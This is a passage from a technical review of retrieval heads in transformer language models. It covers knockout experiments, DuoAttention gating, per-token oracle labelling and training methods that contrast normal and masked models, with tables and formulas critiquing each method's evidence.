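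Unmasked models sometimes made the same mistakes. In one incomplete answer, the top retrieval heads had missed the words "eat a sandwich". When the model invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, as heads do when they retrieve nothing. In a third kind of error, the heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence. These observations don't establish a cause on their own, but they connect the knockout results to errors that models make without intervention.

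Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on other tasks. For document questions, they took paragraphs from recent news articles, so that the model couldn't rely on memory, and had GPT-4 write questions and answers about them. They scored Mistral's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. On both, they compared direct answers with chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning first.

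| Task | No heads masked | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought (%) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer (%) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, chain-of-thought (%) | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct answer (%) | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

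The result is clearest on the news questions, because masking random heads had almost no effect there. The losses of 9.2% and 23.1% that the paper reports are differences in points from the random-head results. Compared with the unmasked model, masking 100 retrieval heads removed 42% of the score.

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought depends on retrieval heads because the model has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. In one example with 100 heads masked, the problem gives the prices of shorts, trousers and shoes, and the model leaves the shoes out of the total. The GSM8K comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because direct answers were right only 2.5% of the time before masking, so their accuracy could hardly fall. MMLU is a better comparison because direct-answer accuracy started at 57.0% and barely changed.

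Masking 100 random heads also cut chain-of-thought accuracy on GSM8K by more than half, so only part of the loss is specific to retrieval heads. A long answer may give a damaged model more chances to make a mistake.

None of these results isolates the effect of distance. A GSM8K problem is only a few sentences long, so a head that copies numbers from two sentences back would matter a great deal on this benchmark and could still be a streaming head. Wu and colleagues come closest to testing distance when they compare two Mistral releases. Version 0.1 used a sliding window and failed the needle test, while version 0.2 used full attention and passed. But the sliding window applied to the whole model, and the two releases were trained separately.

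### What the score misses

Because only the largest weight counts, a head that puts 45% of its weight on the attention sink and 40% on the right needle token scores zero for that token. But if the sink's value is close to zero, as in the earlier worked example, most of the head's output comes from the needle. Scores also depend on the exact scoring rule. In the open model OLMo, Bayram found a correlation of only 0.54 between a one-pass version of the score and a stricter measure of copying.

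A head can also pass without contributing to the answer, because the score ignores the value vectors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that attend to the same words. Sorting by attention would favour the first, which gives those words a weight of 0.30 but does nothing to raise the right answer's logit, over the second, which gives them a weight of only 0.08 but raises it substantially.

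Counting copied tokens also works poorly when the model paraphrases, because its words no longer match those in the needle. When the answer required inference instead of copying, Gema and colleagues found that the top head's average retrieval score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on ordinary needles. Some heads found by copying seem to help with paraphrase too. Wu and colleagues give examples in which masking 100 retrieval heads ruins a paraphrase, while masking 100 random heads leaves it mostly intact. They report no scores for this, and the examples can't reveal heads that work only on paraphrases.

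The score also misses heads that prepare information for other heads to fetch. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers multiple-choice questions. A "gather" head in layer 16 condenses each option into the line break at its end. An "aggregate" head in layer 17 then reads those line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the correct option.

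Bick and colleagues removed all the layers after layer 17, and all the heads in layers 16 and 17 except a gather head and an aggregate head. The remaining model got 66.3% on MMLU. Without the gather head it got 24.4%, and without the aggregate head 25.6%, both about the level of guessing. Its average on tests that depend mainly on stored knowledge was about 39% in all three cases.

Neither head would get credit from the retrieval score on such a question. The gather head acts while the model processes the prompt, before it outputs anything. The aggregate head attends most to a line break, but the model outputs a letter. Bick and colleagues say their result challenges the view that retrieval heads are individually responsible for recall. The knockouts don't settle this, because removing either head in a pair can break the whole mechanism.

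### Training on the contrast

A model with its retrieval heads masked gives a ready supply of badly grounded answers, and researchers have used these to improve the original model. In DeCoRe, Gema and colleagues run the normal and masked models side by side and choose each token using

$$(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{normal}} - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that each model gives the token, and $\alpha$ grows when the normal model is less certain. This penalises tokens that the masked model also favours. They tested it on questions about documents in which someone had replaced the correct answer with another name, so the model had to follow the document instead of its memory. Masking ten heads lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 60.6% to 42.9%. Using the contrast raised it to 66.1%.

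In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) present RetMask, a method that builds the contrast into the model's weights, so no second model has to run afterwards. They find the retrieval heads with Wu and colleagues' score and zero-ablate them to make the masked model. The normal and masked models then answer the same set of about 294,000 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

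Ma and Okazaki train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. For a request $x$, with normal answer $y_w$ and masked answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

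averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the normal answer becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the masked answer becomes less likely.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score on HELMET, a broad set of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at a length of 128,000 tokens. Scores rose from 3.09 to 5.25 for generating text with citations and from 13.73 to 18.16 for ranking passages by relevance. Simple recall hardly changed, from 95.13 to 95.44, because it had little room to improve.

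Much of the average gain doesn't depend on retrieval heads. When Ma and Okazaki masked the same number of other heads instead, training raised the average to 47.19. When they took the worse answers from a smaller model, with no masking, the average reached 47.53. The citation and ranking gains are more specific to retrieval heads, because none of the control methods came close to matching them, and ranking got slightly worse under all of the controls.

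Gains were smaller for other models. Qwen3-8B rose from 44.73 to 45.62 at 128,000 tokens, and masking random heads worked about as well. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 25.00 to 25.59 at 64,000 tokens, its maximum length. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between models to how widely retrieval is spread across heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few heads have very high scores, and masking 40 retrieval heads makes the answers clearly worse. In models where retrieval is spread across more heads, the remaining heads can compensate, so masking changes the answers less. The explanation is plausible but is based on four models.

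All this training used short texts. For Llama, requests averaged 64 tokens and answers 495, so the masked model's errors came largely from losing nearby information. For example, when asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the masked model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and got the address wrong. Training on these texts strengthened the same heads that Wu and colleagues' score picks out in needle tests. The average retrieval score of Llama's 40 masked heads rose by 0.051, while that of the other heads rose by only 0.001.

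## DuoAttention: a learned switch between full and local attention

The retrieval score in the last section depends on where a head attends while the model copies. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao and colleagues instead mask distant text from a head and measure how the model's output changes. They define retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". This definition covers long-range heads whether or not they copy text, and the rest are streaming heads.

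The definition does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant, or on what text to measure it. Xiao and colleagues settle both questions with a training procedure, which also replaces the slow process of masking heads one at a time.

### One gate for each KV head

Each KV head gets a gate, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of the head's output. One version comes from full attention and the other from the local window. For KV head $j$ in layer $i$,

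$$\text{output}_{i,j} = \alpha_{i,j} \cdot \text{full}_{i,j} + (1 - \alpha_{i,j}) \cdot \text{windowed}_{i,j}$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head's attention unchanged, and a gate of 0 applies ordinary window masking. In models with grouped-query attention, one gate controls all the query heads that share a KV head. Llama-3-8B therefore needs 256 gates, while Llama-2-7B, which has no such sharing, needs 1,024.

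All gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates. The 2019 experiment with learned spans also trained the model's weights.

Xiao and colleagues create the training text by inserting ten random passkeys at random places in passages from books, and the model has to recite all ten at the end. They describe each passkey as 32 tokens long when explaining the method, but as 32 words long when describing the experiments. The passages range from 1,000 tokens to a maximum that depends on the model (32,000 tokens for long-context models). The local window consists of 128 sink tokens and the 256 most recent tokens.

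The model processes each text with full attention and again with the gates in place. The loss compares the last hidden states from the two runs, $H_{\text{full}}$ and $H_{\text{mixed}}$, and adds a charge for open gates:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t=T-l+1}^{T} \left\lVert H_{\text{full}}^{(n)}[t] - H_{\text{mixed}}^{(n)}[t] \right\rVert^2 + 0.05 \sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{i,j}|$$

$N$ is the number of texts, $T$ is the length of a text, and the last $l$ tokens are the recited passkeys. Training takes 2,000 steps with one text per step, and a few hours on eight GPUs.

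A rough calculation shows what a gate measures. Let $D$ be the squared change in the hidden states when one head is fully masked, summed over the passkey tokens. If the hidden states shift in proportion to $1-\alpha$, the part of the loss that depends on this gate is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 D + 0.05\,\alpha$$

This is lowest at $\alpha = 1 - 0.025/D$, or at 0 if $D$ is below 0.025. A head with $D = 0.05$ gets a gate of 0.5, one with $D = 0.25$ gets 0.9, and one with $D = 2.5$ gets 0.99. So the gates can rank heads, but they compress the differences among heads with large $D$.

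After training, Xiao and colleagues choose what share of KV heads will keep full attention and set a threshold on the gates to match. Heads whose gates are above the threshold keep full attention, and the rest attend only to their local window.

### Passkeys or ordinary text

Few tokens in ordinary text need distant context, so a head that retrieves it has little effect on the average loss. The penalty for an open gate is the same however rarely the head is needed, so training may close the gate even though those few tokens need the head. In the passkey texts, by contrast, every scored token repeats something placed much earlier.

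Xiao and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 by training gates with an ordinary language-modelling loss on all tokens of natural text. They then asked the model for an 8-word passkey hidden at 100 different depths in a 30,000-word text. Gates trained on passkeys worked much better than gates trained with the language-modelling loss. The paper plots this result as curves and doesn't give the numbers.

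But passkeys may also lead the gates to favour heads that continue a copied string over heads that use the question to find the right string. As with Wu and colleagues' needles, an induction head can supply every token of a passkey after the first, and those tokens make up about 310 of the 320 that are scored.

*Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) presents the main challenge to the passkey method. Its method, PruLong, also learns a gate for each head, but it trains them with next-token prediction on books, code and other natural text. During training, the gates are mostly at or near 0 or 1, and a separate term steers the share of windowed heads towards a target. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 70% of heads restricted to 128 sinks and 1,024 recent tokens.

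| Gates trained with | Recall | Questions with retrieved documents | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 95.2 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 22.0 |
| DuoAttention, natural text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, natural text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 38.0 |

Natural text gave worse recall than passkeys with DuoAttention's loss, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues, but far better recall with PruLong's loss and gates. So the weak signal in ordinary text is an obstacle, but a different training method can overcome it. PruLong also trains on about a billion tokens, compared with at most 64 million in Xiao and colleagues' runs. More training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because four times as many steps on natural text raised DuoAttention's recall only to 39.3. Bhaskar and colleagues changed the loss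 and the type of gate together, so the table doesn't show which matters more.

### Attention profiling and incomplete windows

An alternative is attention profiling, which sorts heads by their attention weights on a test text. *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) feeds the model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times and measures how much weight each head puts on earlier copies of the current token, and how much on the tokens that followed those copies. It keeps the 14% of heads that put the most weight on the following tokens, called induction heads, and the 1% that put the most weight on the earlier copies, called echo heads.

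Such profiling finds useful heads. On questions about English documents, a Qwen model scored 46.94% with full attention. It scored 45.48% when only the selected heads attended to the whole text and the rest were limited to the latest 4,000 tokens. When randomly chosen heads kept full attention instead, it scored 40.7%, about the same as when no heads did.

Xiao and colleagues report that their gates clearly beat attention profiling at passkey retrieval in the Mistral model, again without figures. They gave both methods the same passkey texts, so they didn't test RazorAttention with its own repeated random tokens. They also compared DuoAttention with FastGen, another method that profiles heads by attention. On 16 long-text tasks with Llama-3-8B, FastGen averaged 32.82 and DuoAttention 40.01, although FastGen kept slightly more in memory. FastGen also differs in which tokens it discards, so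 poor head selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

DuoAttention also tested gates trained with windows that contained only the sinks or only the recent tokens. Both versions identified heads less well than the combined window, probably because each hides tokens that local heads use. A sink-only window hides the nearby words, so a head that always reads the previous word looks as if it needs full attention. A recent-only window hides the sink, which in the earlier worked example made a local head look too dependent on hidden tokens.

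The window can be smaller once the heads are chosen. In the Mistral model, performance on passkey retrieval and MMLU levelled off at 16 sinks and 64 recent tokens. The streaming heads in that model therefore seem to need very little of the past, at least for these two tests.

### Results with a quarter and a half of the heads

For the main tests, Xiao and colleagues kept full attention in 25% of the heads in a Llama-2-7B model with a 32,000-token limit, and in 50% of the KV heads in a Llama-3-8B model extended to about a million tokens. The other heads attended only to 64 sink tokens and the 256 most recent tokens.

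Both models did about as well on needle tests as they did with full attention. The Llama-3 model found needles in texts of 1,048,000 tokens, although its gates were trained on texts no longer than 32,000 tokens. Methods that discard tokens from every head used the same amount of memory but failed at many needle depths.

LongBench is a harder test of the head selection because its 21 tasks include summarization, questions about documents and code completion. With DuoAttention, the Llama-3 model averaged 40.21, compared with 40.08 with full attention. The Llama-2 model averaged 34.49, about 8% below its full-attention score of 37.52. The best competing method at the same memory budget scored 35.76 on Llama-3 and 29.78 on Llama-2.

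The Llama-3 average obscures losses on some tasks. Scores on the two code-completion tasks rose by 6 and 7 points, while scores on the other 19 tasks fell by about half a point on average. All three competing methods also beat full attention on one of the code tasks, so the gain there probably has little to do with which heads kept full attention. The score on a Chinese news classification task dropped from 38.0 to 30.0. Llama-2 passed the needle tests, but its score for summarizing chat conversations fell from 42.10 to 33.10 and its score for answering questions about English documents fell from 33.95 to 25.49, so the heads that matter for reciting passkeys don't cover everything a model does with a long text.

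These tests also restrict streaming heads less than full window masking does. The model reads a long prompt in chunks, here of 32,000 tokens, and discards a streaming head's older tokens only after each chunk. The computational complexity that Xiao and colleagues give for this step implies that a streaming head can still read everything earlier in its own chunk. If the text is shorter than 32,000 tokens, that covers nearly the whole prompt, and the restriction applies only to the model's answer and the last 50 prompt tokens, which they process as if the model had generated them. Streaming heads could therefore have copied information from distant tokens to later ones before the restriction began. Bhaskar and colleagues found that cutting the chunk size from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered performance by up to 20%, both for DuoAttention and for PruLong. The million-token needle tests have this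 weakness to a lesser degree because their texts span more than 30 chunks.

### Why half the heads and not 5%

A quarter or a half is far more than the 3% to 6% of heads that qualify under Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, or the roughly 2% that *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) keeps after knocking heads out one at a time. Sharing accounts for part of the difference, because one long-range query head makes its whole group count as long-range.

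Suppose 5% of query heads are long-range and are scattered independently across groups of four, the group size in Llama-3-8B. The chance that a group contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185$$

So 18.5% of the groups would count as long-range. In Llama-3-8B, about 51 long-range query heads would be spread over about 47 of the 256 groups. They could occupy as few as 13 groups (5%) if packed as tightly as possible, or as many as 51 (20%) if no two shared a group.

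Larger groups inflate the share further, to 30% with seven query heads per group under the same assumption. In *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained similar gates on three models and could restrict fewer heads to local attention in the one with groups of seven. They attribute this to the group size.

The calculation assumes that one long-range query head is enough to label the whole group as long-range. *Autonomy-of-Heads* instead scores each query head from the model's weights alone and averages the scores within the group, so one long-range head among three local ones may leave the group labelled as streaming.

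Sharing keys and values can raise 5% to at most 20%, well short of 50%. It also can't explain the 25% in Llama-2-7B, where every query head has its own keys and values. Part of the remaining gap comes from the definition. Restricting heads to the 256 most recent tokens also identifies those that read something 300 tokens back and those that read distant text without copying it.

The rest comes from 25% and 50% being budgets. Xiao and colleagues chose them because accuracy stayed close to that of full attention, and that choice determines the threshold on the gates. *PRISM* (2026), a later paper on hardware for long texts, wrongly reports them as the shares of heads that DuoAttention "identifies" as retrieval heads. The gates do provide some evidence of a difference between the two kinds of model, since a smaller proportion of them stay high in Llama-2-7B than in Mistral or Llama-3.

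Results vary with the share of KV heads that keep full attention, and there is no obvious cutoff. Du and colleagues applied DuoAttention to a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a window of 16 sinks and 64 recent tokens, and tested it on reasoning questions with 64,000-token inputs. Accuracy was 49.25% when all heads kept full attention, 48.75% when 60% did, 35.25% at 40%, and 1.5% at 20%.

The share of full-attention heads a model needs also depends on the task. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for the smallest memory use at which a model keeps 90% of its original score. With DuoAttention, this was 49% of full memory use for questions with retrieved documents, 58% for recall and 91% for travel planning. These figures are somewhat higher than the share of heads with full attention, because streaming heads use some memory too. Choosing the heads better also lowers the share needed. In their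 table above, keeping full attention in 30% of heads gave a recall score of 91.4 when PruLong chose the heads and 49.2 when DuoAttention did.

### A gate doesn't measure one head alone

All the gates train at the same time, so the value each one settles at depends on the others. The earlier approximation extends to two heads. Suppose masking either head shifts the hidden states in the same direction, with $D = 0.02$ for each. This is below the 0.025 limit, so either gate would close if tested alone. Masking both heads doubles the shift and quadruples its square to 0.08. The loss for the pair is lowest when the two gates add up to 0.75, for example with both partly open at 0.375.

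Conversely, masking two heads together can change nothing even if masking either one alone would do serious damage. This happens when the two masks shift the hidden states by equal amounts in opposite directions, and training can then close both gates. Real networks aren't this linear, but the examples show why a head with a gate of 0 may still be important on its own.

Joint training helps with saving memory because the final model restricts many heads at once. Its weakness is the last step, which sets every gate to 0 or 1. If the two heads with gates at 0.375 both fall below the threshold, both switch to local attention and the squared change is 0.08, a combination that training had avoided. Bhaskar and colleagues cite this mismatch between trained and final gates as a reason for keeping PruLong's gates close to 0 or 1 throughout training.

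Ghaddar and colleagues avoid the problem by searching directly over sets of heads, with each head either fully restricted or not restricted at all. With 75% of the KV heads in Qwen3-8B restricted to a 1,024-token window, their method scored 72.7 on needle tests. The best of six methods that rank heads once in advance scored 64.9, and the original model scored 99.1. The comparison didn't include DuoAttention, so it is unclear how much of the gain over ranking its joint gates would achieve.

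The training task also affects how heads rank by gate value. Du and colleagues used the same kind of gate and window as DuoAttention, but trained the gates by reinforcement learning on 3,000 maths problems. The model wrote out its reasoning, and training rewarded correct final answers and penalised open gates. In two of the three models, restricting the heads with the highest gate values from this training damaged reasoning much more than restricting DuoAttention's top heads. In the third, the damage was similar.

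The errors differed too. The models mostly kept reasoning until they ran out of space when DuoAttention's top heads were restricted, but more often repeated themselves or gave wrong answers when the reasoning heads were restricted. Whether a head counts as long-range therefore depends on the task, because a head that hardly affects passkey retrieval may matter a great deal in a long chain of reasoning.

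### Twelve gates in a hybrid model

In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (October 2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University used DuoAttention's gates to compare two hybrid models that differ only in how they were trained. Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. This saves memory but makes exact retrieval harder. Each model has 510 million parameters and 24 layers. Six of the layers use attention, with two KV heads each, so each model has only 12 gates to train.

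One model trained normally, while the other trained with its recurrent layers frozen for roughly the first eleventh of training, so that the attention layers could learn retrieval first. Shen and colleagues argue that the two kinds of layer compete, because once one of them can retrieve something, the model makes fewer errors and the other has less to learn from. In a much smaller model, freezing the recurrent layers raised the training signal in the attention layers to about ten times its usual size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found a related effect in models that combine full attention with sliding-window attention, where retrieval heads began to train much later when the windows were large.

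The gate training closely follows DuoAttention, with ten 32-word passkeys, 128 sinks and 256 recent tokens. It runs for 1,000 steps on texts of 16,384 tokens. Unlike in DuoAttention, the penalty is 0.05 times the average gate value instead of the sum, so with 12 gates the penalty on each is a twelfth as large. The gate values can't be compared with those in Xiao and colleagues' paper, but they still rank the heads within each model.

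Shen and colleagues then restricted more and more of the KV heads to the local window, starting with those with the lowest gate values. At each stage they asked 640 questions, one for each of the ten passkeys in each of 64 documents, and checked only the first token of the answer. The first token is a suitable test because an induction head can't find it by continuing from the token before it. But this test doesn't show whether the model could have recited the rest of the passkey.

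In the normally trained model, accuracy dropped substantially only when the last head, which had the highest gate, lost its distant context. In the other model, accuracy stayed largely unchanged at first, then fell sharply as the three heads with the highest gates were restricted. Shen and colleagues conclude that the normally trained model has one retrieval head and the other has three.

The count of one comes from measurements with 11 and then 12 heads restricted. The count of three is less certain because there are measurements with eight and ten heads restricted, but not nine. If accuracy had already fallen at ten, the ninth head could have caused part of the drop, in which case the count would be four.

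The order in which the heads were restricted also limits the conclusion. The normal model's curve shows that one head with full attention is enough when the other 11 are local. Restricting this head alone might not hurt, since one of the others might do the same work when it can read the whole text. Restricting the heads from the highest gate down would test this, but Shen and colleagues report only the order from the lowest up. The recurrent layers kept their access to the past throughout and may have helped before the last attention head was restricted, but the final drop shows that they couldn't fully make up for that restriction.

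One model had one long-range head among its 12 KV heads (8%), and the other had three (25%). Both had the same architecture, training text and test, so the share of long-range heads can depend on the order in which parts of a model learn. There was only one training run of each kind at this size, so some of the difference could be chance. The model with three also scored higher on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests (29.42% against 25.25%).

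## Whether a head is long-range for every token

DuoAttention trains one gate for each KV head and uses the result for every token of every text. But a head might need distant text for only a few tokens. Donhauser and colleagues therefore check whether a head's local window is enough each time the head computes its output for a query token. They compare this with fixed lists, which label each head once for all tokens.

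### Labelling a head again for each query

The rule splits the sum in the softmax denominator into two parts. One covers the 128-token local window $\mathcal{I}$, and the other covers every token outside it:

$$A_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} e^{s_i}, \qquad A_{\text{distant}} = \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}} e^{s_i}$$

The head counts as local for this query if

$$\frac{A_{\text{local}}}{A_{\text{local}} + A_{\text{distant}}} \ge \tau$$

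where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.6. Window masking then applies to the local heads, and every other head attends to the whole text as usual.

Donhauser and colleagues call this rule an oracle because it needs all the distant attention scores, which a local window is supposed to make unnecessary. The rule also ignores the value vectors, so its labels alone would be weak evidence. However, the experiments restrict the heads labelled local to a local window and check whether the model's answers get worse.

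The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The tests included six RULER tasks at lengths of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, ten LongBench tasks, and long versions of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The long versions mixed five useful worked examples with 55 irrelevant ones. They used Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, because the tuned model can solve the problems without any examples.

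Donhauser and colleagues call a head consistently local if the rule labels it local more than 95% of the time, and often long-range if the rule labels it local less than 50% of the time. The remaining heads switch between local and long-range. On RULER, about half of the heads in Llama-3-8B were consistently local, and the rest either switched or were often long-range.

Whether a head is labeled local or long-range seems to depend on the information needed to generate each token. When the researchers kept a long RULER prompt but replaced its question with a request to describe language models in a few sentences, nearly every head outside the first layer became local. On a task that asks for the most frequent words in a text, the share of local heads varied strongly from one generated token to the next.

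On RULER, a fixed list could restrict about 70% of Llama-3-8B's heads to local attention before performance suffered, and the oracle could restrict about 90% on average. On LongBench, the oracle gained 5 to 10 percentage points. On the long programming test, the oracle could restrict more than 95% of heads, while performance with a fixed list fell clearly once more than 80% were restricted. A badly chosen list doesn't explain the gap, because the list contained the heads that the oracle most often labelled local on the evaluation prompts themselves.

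The restriction applies only while the model generates its answer, after it has read the prompt with full attention. The 90% therefore doesn't show that the model could read a long prompt with only a tenth of its heads attending to all of it.

### Estimating the distant sum

To save computation, a rule has to predict $A_{\text{distant}}$ without calculating every distant score. Donhauser and colleagues do this by treating the distant keys as draws from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu_K$ and covariance $\Sigma_K$. The scores for a query $q$ then follow a bell curve too, and the average of $e^s$ has a simple formula. With $N$ distant tokens,

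$$A_{\text{distant}} \approx N e^{\mu_s + \sigma_s^2/2}, \qquad \mu_s = \frac{q\mu_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \quad \sigma_s^2 = \frac{q\Sigma_K q^{\top}}{d}$$

The computation this estimate requires doesn't grow with the length of the text. The assumption is false for individual keys, since each one encodes a different position, but the estimate only has to be accurate enough to place the head on the correct side of the threshold. It is typically wrong by a factor of 2 to 5, while the local and distant sums usually differ by a factor of 15 to 50. The margin is narrower for the heads that most often need distant text.

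A needle is the hardest case for this estimate. Suppose the scores of 10,000 distant tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the local sum is 40,000. The formula puts the distant sum at about 16,500. If one distant token instead has a score of 12, it adds about 163,000 to the true sum but hardly changes the mean or the variance, so the estimate rises by less than 1%. The predictor then estimates that 71% of the weight is in the local window and labels the head local, although the true share is 18%. In Llama-3-8B, among heads that switch, the predictor also mislabelled long-range heads as local more often than the reverse.

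Even so, the predictor matched or beat a fixed list in most tests with 85% of heads restricted. Qwen2-7B at 16,000 tokens was an exception, though its score was very low even with full attention. The estimate was more reliable across tasks when $\mu_K$ and $\Sigma_K$ came from a prompt of random words instead of the current text. Donhauser and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

### Different heads for different copied tokens

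*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* studies a similar question about copying. It uses the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues without averaging it over the answer, so at each generated token a head scores 1 if it copies from the needle and 0 otherwise. The needle gives a long random identifier as "the magic word".

The experiments use Jaccard similarity to compare the heads that score 1 at a given step, here called active heads, with a fixed list of the 20 heads that score best on average. Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The last column of the table is a lower bound calculated from the other figures.

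| Model | Active heads per step | Active at least once | Similarity to top 20 | Similarity to top 100 | Active heads that are in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.12 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.10 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.18 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 | at least 98% |
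| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.06 | at least 98% |

The set of active heads changes quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the sets at one step and the next was only 0.28. Two sets of 13 heads with that similarity would share about six.

The similarity to the top 20 is low partly because the two sets differ in size. Thirteen active heads can't score above 0.65 against a list of 20, even if all 13 are on it. A similarity of 0.35 means that roughly nine of the 13 were on the list.

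The lower similarity to the top 100 is evidence that the active heads mostly come from a somewhat larger fixed pool, although the paper draws the opposite conclusion. Thirteen active heads can have a similarity of at most 0.13 to a list of 100, so an average of 0.12 means nearly all of them were on it. Copying rotates among heads, but mostly within a pool of 6% to 15% of the model's heads. Many of the 238 heads that were active at least once in Llama-3.1-8B must have been active very rarely.

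The researchers then ran Llama-3.1-8B normally at each step, noted which heads were active, discarded the token, and generated it again with those heads disabled. For comparison, they disabled the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. The model failed at nearly every text length and needle position without its active heads, but at only some lengths and positions in the other two conditions.

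The comparison favours the active heads in two ways. The researchers chose those heads after seeing which ones attended to the right token. They also matched the two conditions only on the average number of disabled heads. The number of active heads varies between steps, with a standard deviation of 7.7. A step with 25 active heads would lose all 25 in the active condition, while the fixed condition disabled about 13 heads at every step and could leave many active heads working.

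A second experiment disabled an increasing number of active heads in texts of 5,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% by 20 disabled heads. Other heads became active in response. Once at least five heads were disabled, an average of 4.5 to 7 replacements from the fixed top 20 became active at the step with the most replacements, but they weren't enough to preserve accuracy. The paper calls the active heads irreplaceable. It is safer to conclude only that heads that start copying after the others are disabled can't make up for the loss of most of the heads that were copying that token.

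On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, disabling the heads that scored high at each step again hurt performance more than disabling heads from a fixed list. Because answers there needn't repeat the text, the researchers scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the supporting facts, leaving out attention sinks and nearby tokens.

Choosing heads at each step was less useful in a practical test, which used five heads to select the passages that the model could read while answering HotpotQA questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 55.9 when a small trained network predicted the best heads at each step and 51.0 with five fixed heads. With ten heads, the scores were 38.8 and 37.7. For Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads scored higher, at 53.9 compared with 49.9. The other three models gained less than 2 points from choosing at each step.

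### Ranking heads from a single document

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, describe head behaviour as "highly stable and largely input-agnostic", which seems to contradict these results. They place the same needle at the beginning and end of a long web document. If $\mathcal{N}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\mathcal{N}_{\text{post}}$ are the positions of the two copies, and $A_h(t,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on token $j$ from token $t$, the head's score is

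$$R_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_{\text{post}}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}_{\text{post}}} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_{\text{pre}}} A_h(t, j)$$

This score is the attention mass from the later copy to the earlier one, averaged over the later copy's tokens. In two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the scores were so consistent across documents that Zhou and colleagues calibrated on a single long sequence. They don't report a correlation, and they warn that the division of heads might be less reliable on very different kinds of text.

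The best-scoring 210 of 1,536 query heads, about 14%, serve as retrieval heads. The rest can read only four sink tokens and the latest 8,192 tokens. After about 600 steps of training to imitate the original model, one of the restricted models averaged 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original. This shows that a fixed list can work very well, though the training may have repaired some mistakes in the choice of heads. The retrieval heads also read only part of the text while generating, so the score reflects that restriction as well as the choice of heads.

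Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CateKV*, found similar stability with a different measure. They call a head consistent if it keeps attending to the same few tokens, and adaptive if its attention moves around. They used each of 200 Wikipedia passages separately to classify 30% of heads as adaptive, and every classification overlapped by more than 80% with the overall one. Random classifications would agree on about 58% of heads. The list of adaptive heads was therefore stable across passages, although those heads by definition change what they attend to from one step to the next.

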